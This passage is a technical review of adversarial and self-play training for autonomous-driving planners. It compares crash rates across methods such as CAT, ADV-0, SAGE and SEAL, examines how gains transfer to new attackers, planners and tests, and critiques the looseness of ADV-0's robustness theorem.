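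This comparison of each planner before and after fine-tuning combines the effects of meeting attacks and practising in closed loop. Closed-loop practice can correct the compounding errors of imitation even in ordinary traffic. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning the same planners for just as long on log replay. ADV-0's reinforcement-learning experiments include such a control. The crash rate in ordinary scenes was 20.9% after training on log replay and 15.9% after training with ADV-0, a relative cut of 24%, while route completion was 69.2% and 74.2%, respectively. Attacks can therefore produce a gain of this size, but these results don't show how much they contributed to the gains for PlanTF and SMART.

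### Self-play as a rival

Clean training on log replay is a weak baseline in one respect, because the other cars never react to the ego vehicle. In self-play, copies of the policy being trained drive all the cars, and each copy tries to reach its own destination. Dangerous situations arise without a designed attacker, because the copies compete for the same gaps and make mistakes, especially early in training.

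Self-play avoids several problems with adversarial vehicles. It doesn't need a generator or a measure of plausibility, and a copy of the policy has no reason to ram another car, because it would lose reward too. Its main weakness is that the copies can settle on habits that human drivers don't share, such as always yielding to the car on the left. Reckless driving also disappears from training as the policy improves, unless the designers make some copies impatient or careless.

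In 2025, Apple researchers presented GigaFlow, a driving policy trained by self-play on more than a billion kilometres of simulated driving, with no recordings of human drivers. It outperformed earlier methods on three established benchmarks. By comparison, Adv-BMT's 1 million steps amount to about 28 hours of driving at ten steps a second.

The CAT and Adv-BMT experiments and ADV-0's main comparisons do not include a self-play policy, so they can't show whether a designed attacker adds anything that self-play would miss. Testing this would require giving both methods the same simulator, policy network and computing budget. Matching the number of simulation steps instead would be misleading, because in a scene with 20 cars a self-play policy gets 20 drivers' worth of experience at every step, while CAT's policy gets one.

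## When the gain does not carry over to new conditions

Many of these experiments tested a policy in the simulator it had trained in, often against the same kind of attacker. On the road, the other drivers, the density of traffic and the detector's mistakes will all be different. An engineer may also want to reuse the training scenes for another planner. Transfer is the share of the gain that remains after such a change. If training lowers the crash rate by 10 points against the attacker it used and by 6 points against a new one, the policy has kept 60% of its gain. Both reductions have to be measured against a clean-trained policy on the same test, because one test may be harder than another.

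### A different attacker

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports the broadest test against new attackers. The team trained policies with six reinforcement-learning algorithms, using five seeds for each, then tested them on 100 new Waymo scenes, both as recorded and with attacks from four generators. The table gives average crash rates, with the reduction relative to clean training in brackets.

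| Test scenes | Clean training | CAT training | ADV-0 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT's attacks | 36.8% | 31.3% (5.5) | 27.1% (9.7) |
| ADV-0's attacks | 37.4% | 33.2% (4.2) | 28.9% (8.5) |
| SAGE's attacks | 33.9% | 30.7% (3.2) | 26.3% (7.6) |
| Scripted attacks | 31.0% | 26.1% (4.9) | 21.7% (9.3) |
| No attack | 20.9% | 18.3% (2.6) | 15.9% (5.0) |

Against new attackers, CAT kept between 58% and 89% of its 5.5-point gain. Randomness in training could shift each of these smaller gains by about a point, so they are all probably real, but the differences between them may not be. ADV-0's gain was larger against CAT's attacks and the scripted ones than against its own.

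The averages don't strongly support the paper's claim that the rival methods "degrade when applied to unseen adversarial distributions". CAT-trained policies crashed less under SAGE's attacks and the scripted ones than under CAT's own. Policies trained on scripted attacks gained 3.1 points against those attacks and 5.7 points against CAT's, where CAT-trained policies gained slightly less.

The averages hide large differences between algorithms. The next table shows how many points CAT training cut from each algorithm's crash rate. PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag are versions of PPO and SAC with an added limit on safety violations.

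| Algorithm | CAT's attacks | Scripted attacks | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.9 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| PPO-Lag | 6.8 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| SAC | 2.6 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| SAC-Lag | 2.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| TD3 | 11.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

With five seeds per algorithm, a difference of 2 points is weak evidence, so GRPO's small losses may be chance. TD3's drop from 11.2 to 4.3 is less likely to be chance, because its results varied little between seeds. AlignADV and *Lamarck's Driving School* both used TD3, the algorithm whose gain from CAT depended most on facing CAT's own attacks.

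Training against a frozen adversary can leave a policy more likely to crash than clean training does. In another TD3 experiment, ADV-0 tuned the generator against the untrained policy and then left it unchanged for the rest of training. Averaged over the five kinds of test scene, the crash rate was 37.8%, compared with 34.4% after clean training and 25.5% when the generator kept adapting. In ARC, training a car-following policy against a single frozen adversary also left it more vulnerable to new ones.

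Fine-tuning with ADV-0 cut the planner PlanTF's crash rate by 12.7 percentage points under ADV-0's attacks and by 10 to 11 points under each of the other three attackers, but only from 22.0% to 19.9% in ordinary scenes. Results for the other planner, SMART, were similar, with a fall of 2.5 points in ordinary scenes. Both planners' average improvement of about a quarter therefore overstates their gain in the traffic they would mostly meet.

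### Varying the strength of the attack

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which specialisation was much clearer. It introduces SAGE, a generator with an adjustable level of aggression. Two senior researchers worked on both this paper and the ADV-0 paper.

SAGE starts with a motion generator trained on real traffic and fine-tunes two copies of it on pairs of paths. A path that obeys the map always beats one that leaves the road or crosses a solid line. Between two paths that obey the map, the better one has the higher score

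w × harm − (1 − w) × implausibility.

One copy trains with a w above one half and becomes aggressive, while the other trains with the two weights exchanged and stays close to normal driving. SAGE then blends the parameters of the two networks:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)·θ_realistic + λ·θ_aggressive.

Changing λ makes the attacker milder or harsher without any retraining. Against one policy trained with reinforcement learning, the mildest setting caused a crash in 11% of scenes, the middle one in 14% and the harshest in 28%. During training, SAGE gradually raises both λ and the share of scenes with an attack, so the policy encounters mild and harsh versions of the same situations.

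Nie and colleagues tested every policy against three generators, with these crash rates:

| Training | CAT's attacks | Scripted attacks | SAGE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45.4% | 46.1% | 44% |
| CAT | 29.8% | 38.9% | 37% |
| Scripted | 34.8% | 29.3% | 33% |
| SAGE | 30.7% | 33.4% | 31% |

Each method did best on its own attacks. CAT's gain fell from 15.6 points on its own scenes to about 7 on the others, less than half, while the scripted method kept just under two-thirds of its gain. SAGE gained between 12.7 and 14.7 points everywhere, which Nie and colleagues attribute to the range of intensities in training. That may be right, but SAGE's attacks are also far more plausible than CAT's, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

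Some of the transferred gain probably came from slower driving, which helps against almost any attacker. Under SAGE's attacks, the CAT-trained policy drove 22% slower than the clean-trained one and the script-trained policy drove 32% slower, and both covered less of their routes. The SAGE-trained policy drove slightly faster than the clean-trained one and covered more of its routes (69% compared with 62%).

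### Fewer crashes but more cars off the road

A policy can also avoid a new attacker by steering off the road. In *SEAL*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2025) recorded crashes, road departures and successful arrivals separately, and CAT's transfer looks worse when all three are considered together.

SEAL is their own generator. Like CAT, it chooses from 32 candidate paths for the attacker, but it scores them with a neural network. The network predicts how close the two cars will come and how far the attack will push the ego vehicle from its earlier path, so an attack that forces a swerve counts even without a crash. The attacker follows the chosen path until shortly before the moment of greatest danger, when a learned policy takes over and reacts to the ego vehicle with short manoeuvres such as cutting in or braking hard.

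Stoler and colleagues also tested GOOSE, a generator that learns to reshape another car's recorded path until it causes a collision. The table gives the median of each measure over four seeds.

| Test scenes | Crashes: clean | Crashes: CAT | Crashes: SEAL | Arrivals: clean | Arrivals: CAT | Arrivals: SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE's attacks | 37% | 27% | 27% | 41% | 35% | 44% |
| CAT's attacks | 46% | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% | 42% |
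| SEAL's attacks | 50% | 34% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 38% |
| Ordinary recordings | 21% | 15% | 15% | 48% | 50% | 59% |
| Hard recordings | 38% | 38% | 29% | 28% | 24% | 38% |

The crash reduction from CAT training carried over almost fully to the two generators not used in that training. But CAT-trained policies reached their destination no more often than clean-trained ones, because they left the road much more often. Under SEAL's attacks, for instance, the road-departure rate was 36% for CAT-trained policies and 21% for clean-trained ones. SEAL-trained policies crashed about as often as CAT-trained ones under attack, but they reached their destination more often because they left the road less often.

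This exchange of one failure for another doesn't always happen. In ADV-0's experiments, CAT training lowered the safety cost, which covers both collisions and leaving the road, in all five kinds of test scene. Stoler and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, which may explain the disagreement.

A trainer can check whether the gain carries over by keeping one attack generator out of training. The trainer then tests both the clean-trained and the adversarially trained policy against that generator, counts every run that fails to arrive, whatever the reason, and reports average speed in the same table. If the gain appears only against the generator used in training, the policy has learned patterns specific to that generator.

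### A different planner

Rendering attacks for a camera-based planner takes a lot of compute, so it would help if attacks made for one planner could be reused to train another. Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned SparseDrive on the 50 scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive, and DiffusionDrive on the 50 aimed at SparseDrive.

| Training scenes | SparseDrive's crash rate | DiffusionDrive's crash rate |
|---|---|---|
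| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Aimed at SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Aimed at DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

SparseDrive kept 12.3 points of its 15.8-point gain (78%), while DiffusionDrive kept 6.7 of 18.3 (37%). For both planners, all three training runs with the planner's own scenes scored higher than all three with the borrowed scenes. If the choice of scenes made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 20 for each planner.

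The attacks probably transferred less well than SparseDrive's 78% suggests, since every set of scenes in the study improved that planner. The borrowed scenes, which were aimed at SparseDrive, and the scripted scenes with solved escapes as labels both brought DiffusionDrive's crash rate to 30.8%. Both sets had the same kind of label, so aiming scenes at SparseDrive apparently helped DiffusionDrive no more than a simple script would have.

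Variety doesn't seem to explain the difference either. The attacks on SparseDrive were more varied but transferred badly, while the attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins and helped SparseDrive a lot.

Seyam and colleagues conclude that safety-critical training data is specific to the planner, though they acknowledge that two planners are too few to establish a trend. ADV-0's results suggest that similar policies can share weaknesses. Its team tuned six copies of the generator, each against policies from one of the six learning algorithms, and then used all six to attack a clean-trained PPO policy. Crash rates ranged from 39.1% of scenes for the copy tuned against PPO to 42.0% for the copy tuned against GRPO. All these policies use the same kind of simulated sensor and were trained on the same reward. SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive have different planning heads, so their weaknesses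 may have less in common.

After replacing or substantially retraining a planner, an engineer can run the new planner through an old set of scenes and count the crashes before reusing the set. If the planner already survives most of the scenes, training on them will add little. Comparing a small batch of scenes aimed at the new planner with a control batch of the same number of old scenes would show whether a full new search is worth running.

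### Different traffic

The gain from phantom training can depend on the number of real vehicles around the car. Jin and colleagues always trained with three real vehicles but tested with one to six. The scores below measure agreement with the expert's controls when one or two phantoms are present, and higher is better.

| Real vehicles | Full network, clean training | Full network, phantom training | Plain network, phantom training |
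|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.454 | 0.358 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 0.554 | 0.485 |
| 3 | 0.326 | 0.621 | 0.460 |
| 4 | 0.359 | 0.642 | 0.465 |
| 5 | 0.320 | 0.669 | 0.479 |
| 6 | 0.525 | 0.673 | 0.377 |

Among six vehicles, the plain network scored 0.377 despite its phantom training, while the full network, trained without phantoms, scored 0.525. The two networks have different designs, so this doesn't show that phantom training did harm. But a policy can train on phantoms, improve in the traffic it trained with, and still perform poorly when three more cars are added.

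The fairer comparison is between the full network trained with phantoms and the same network trained without them. Phantom training raised the score by 0.30 with three real vehicles, by 0.35 with five, and by only about 0.14 with one, two or six. The result for six is odd because the network trained without phantoms suddenly improved there, and Jin and colleagues don't explain why. The weak results with one or two vehicles are easier to explain, because the network recognises a phantom by comparing it with the traffic around it, and one real car provides hardly anything to compare. The share of phantoms also rises from one object in four in training to at least half when there is only one real vehicle, so what the policy learned about how common phantoms are no longer applies.

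The harm from phantom training carried over more reliably than the benefit. In tests without phantoms, phantom training lowered the full network's score by 0.145 among three vehicles and by 0.161 among four.

### Phantoms that look like real cars

Training on phantoms helps only if something in the input distinguishes them from real vehicles, and a new kind of phantom may lack that signal.

A policy that relies on the detector's confidence score can lose its gain when phantoms score higher than they did in training. In the earlier example, phantom scores centred on 0.3 and real ones on 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.15. A phantom that scores 0.7 therefore looks 35 times as likely to be real as false, even before the policy allows for phantoms being rare, so the policy brakes as it would have after clean training. Jin and colleagues object to relying on confidence scores because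 an attack on the perception system can corrupt the score along with the detection.

Losing the benefit in this way is fairly harmless, but mistaking real vehicles for phantoms is worse. With these score distributions and a road where 30% of detections are phantoms, the policy could safely ignore anything that scores below 0.33, which includes only 0.7% of real vehicles. If fog lowers the average score of real vehicles from 0.7 to 0.4, a policy that follows the same rule ignores 32% of them.

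Jin's network identifies ghost vehicles by their behaviour, on the assumption that real vehicles behave logically and ghosts do not. Many phantoms that occur in practice would pass that test. When a detector reports the same car twice at different depths, the duplicate brakes whenever the real car does. A reflection of a moving car also moves smoothly and keeps pace with traffic, and a phantom parked car stays still, as a real one would.

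Here too, the more dangerous case is a real vehicle that resembles the phantoms in training. A policy that has learned to discount whatever doesn't fit the traffic could also discount an adversarial vehicle or a car drifting across the lanes because its driver fell asleep, since neither behaves logically. The simulator's autopilots drove all the real vehicles in Jin's data, so the tests could not reveal this problem.

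The trainer can test for both errors with two test sets. The first should contain a type of phantom held back from training. For example, if training uses phantoms in random positions, the test can use duplicates of real cars, which are easy to add to an object list. The second should contain real vehicles with low confidence scores or erratic motion, for which the policy must still brake. Recorded detector errors would also help, since Bouferroum and colleagues found that learned filters could do well on simulated reflections and badly on real ones.

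### A different way of testing

The measured gain may also depend on the type of test. Challenger, which supplied the near-miss scenes in Seyam's study, also provides an open-loop test, while NeuroNCAP is closed-loop. DiffusionDrive's training sets rank very differently on the two tests.

| Added training scenes | Collisions, Challenger | Distance from recorded path, Challenger | Crash rate, NeuroNCAP |
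|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67% | 2.37 m | 37.5% |
| Recovery | 0.86% | 1.53 m | 34.7% |
| Scripted | 0.78% | 1.38 m | 34.3% |
| Near-miss | 0.63% | 1.22 m | 38.8% |
| Aimed at DiffusionDrive | 1.02% | 1.98 m | 19.2% |

The near-miss scenes gave the best results on Challenger by both measures but did not reduce the closed-loop crash rate, which was 37.5% before and 38.8% afterwards. The targeted scenes halved that crash rate but gave the worst results of the four training sets on Challenger.

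The reason is that Challenger keeps only scenes in which following the ego vehicle's recorded path is safe. A planner that drives exactly as the human did therefore gets a perfect result, while one that brakes or swerves is marked down for deviating from the recording. The near-miss training scenes also came from Challenger's generator, with the same renderer and the same labels, in which the ego vehicle does not react. The planner trained on them was therefore, in effect, tested on the kind of scene it had already seen.

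The choice of label caused the same reversal. On identical scripted scenes, labels from a learned expert led to fewer collisions on Challenger than solved escapes did (0.78% compared with 1.00%), but more crashes in NeuroNCAP. The conflict was milder for SparseDrive. Training on its targeted scenes gave the lowest collision rate on Challenger by a small margin, but also the largest distance from the recorded path.

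A trainer who can run only one test should make it a closed-loop test. Running every candidate policy in two closed-loop simulators is better, to check whether both rank the policies in the same order. Seyam and colleagues used only NeuroNCAP for closed-loop testing and list this as a limitation, so nobody can yet tell how much of the halved crash rate is due to the planners and how much to that simulator.

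### Dangerous moments from real traffic

Generated attacks may differ from real dangers in ways that tests with generated attacks cannot detect. Two teams therefore tested policies on hard situations from Waymo's recordings, without adding an attacker.

Stoler and colleagues scored interacting vehicles by how much their paths mattered for safety, kept the scenes in the top fifth and drew 100 at random. Replaying the human driver's path succeeded in 97% of these scenes, so they were drivable. CAT-trained policies crashed in 38% of runs, the same rate as clean-trained ones, while GOOSE-trained policies crashed in 42% and SEAL-trained policies in 29%. CAT's 6-point gain on ordinary recordings did not appear in these scenes, though a test with 100 scenes and four seeds could have missed a true gain of a few points.

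In one published example, the ego vehicle has to merge to the right with another car close behind. The CAT-trained policy hesitates and slows down, and the other car runs into it. In log replay that car can't brake, whereas a human driver might well have slowed. Some of the crashes caused by hesitation may therefore come from the test method.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* addresses this by running its hard recordings twice, once with log replay and once with simple rule-based drivers that react. The team searched 500 held-out scenes for four kinds of event: vehicles less than 0.4 seconds from a collision, paths that crossed within a second of each other, harsh braking or jerk, and unusual patterns of motion. If the published percentages refer to these 500 scenes, the four groups contain only 37, 17, 16 and 26 scenes. The results below are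 averages over the groups, taken from the runs with reacting traffic.

| Training | Runs with a near miss | Time when only hard braking could prevent a collision | Average shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.5% | 69.7% | 0.59 s |
| CAT | 83.0% | 44.8% | 0.83 s |
| Scripted | 74.5% | 48.8% | 0.86 s |
| ADV-0 | 63.5% | 33.7% | 0.99 s |

Every kind of adversarial training improved all three measures, and the methods ranked in much the same order with log replay. Hard braking here means braking harder than 6 metres per second squared. The ADV-0 policy also drove more smoothly, with about 40% less jerk than the clean-trained policy.

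These results leave out the crash rate, though, and the near-miss rate is a poor substitute because a run that ends in a collision doesn't count as a near miss. By that measure, a policy with 10 crashes and 80 near misses in 100 runs would look worse than one with 40 crashes and 55 near misses. The other two measures make it unlikely that ADV-0's near-miss rate improved because more runs ended in crashes. But those measures could improve because a policy drives slowly, and the results don't include route completion either.

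Both sets of hard scenes come from the same dataset and simulator as the training scenes, so they test for greater danger but not for different cities or sensors. Changing the dataset can change which method does better. In Ye's experiments, the evolved schedule had a crash rate 3 points lower than CAT's on Waymo scenes but 2 points higher on nuScenes. The ADV-0 team says it evaluated on recorded scenes in simulation, not on the road. A track test like the one the University of Michigan reported would add real brakes, tyres and sensor delays.

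A trainer can run a version of this test with little effort. Before training starts, the trainer sets aside the hardest few per cent of the recordings and checks that the human driver got through them. After training, the trainer runs both policies on these recordings, with replayed traffic and with traffic that reacts. The results should include each policy's crashes, arrivals and speed.

### What ADV-0's theorem guarantees

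Tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include, so a mathematical guarantee would be valuable. ADV-0 comes with a theorem that gives a minimum for the policy's expected return in real traffic:

J(real) ≥ J(adversarial) − [ γ·√2 / (1 − γ) ] × V_max × √D.

J(adversarial) is the expected return against the trained attacker. V_max is the largest total reward the policy can expect from any situation, and γ is the discount on later rewards. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the retrained traffic generator and the original one. This divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and it equals zero when they are identical.

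The proof has four steps:

1. It assumes that the original generator, trained on Waymo's recordings, reproduces real traffic.
2. It bounds how much the value of the next moment can change when the retrained generator replaces the original. The limit is 2·V_max times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two generators give to any event.
3. It adds up this change over all later steps, which multiplies it by γ/(1 − γ).
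4. It replaces the total variation distance with √(D/2), an upper limit known as Pinsker's inequality.

ADV-0 uses a discount of 0.99, so step 3 multiplies by 99 and the total penalty is 140 × V_max × √D. With a divergence of only 0.01, the penalty is 14 times the largest possible return. The theorem then guarantees only that the policy's return is above a large negative number, which is true of any policy. If returns can't fall below zero, the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.00005. If they can fall as far as −V_max, the limit is about 0.0002.

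The paper lists a "KL drift" of 0.27 for ADV-0 after 2 million training steps. If this is the divergence in the theorem, the penalty is 73 times V_max. But it may be a different quantity, because the paper also gives a drift of 0.11 for CAT, whose generator doesn't change during training.

A companion theorem about safety has the same weakness. It limits the expected number of safety violations in real traffic to the number under attack plus about 14,000 × √D, where D is the divergence. At a divergence of 0.01, that allows about 1,400 extra violations per run. Since a run ends at its first violation, the limit is too loose to be informative.

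Much of this looseness is avoidable, because ADV-0 draws the attacker's path once, at the start of the scene, while the proof adds a penalty for the difference between the generators at every step. Applying the penalty once makes it far smaller. It becomes the range of possible returns times √(D/2), where D is the divergence between the generators. The penalty is then 7% of the range when D is 0.01 and 37% when D is 0.27.

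Even this version would not cover the attacks the policy trains against, because ADV-0 also selects harmful paths from the 32 the generator proposes. Always choosing the worst of 32 independent proposals creates a divergence of about 2.5, which is large enough to make the tighter bound uninformative too. A higher temperature reduces the divergence.

The first assumption is the larger problem. The theorem is supposed to cover rare, dangerous events, but a generator that reproduces real traffic produces them only as often as they really happen. If something dangerous occurs in one scene in a thousand, the divergence between those scenes and traffic as a whole is ln 1,000, or 6.9, and no version of the bound guarantees anything about the policy's performance at that divergence. The paper calls its assumption strong and limits the guarantee to events that the original generator treats as plausible.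 The guarantee does not cover sensor phantoms, because the generator models only how other road users move.
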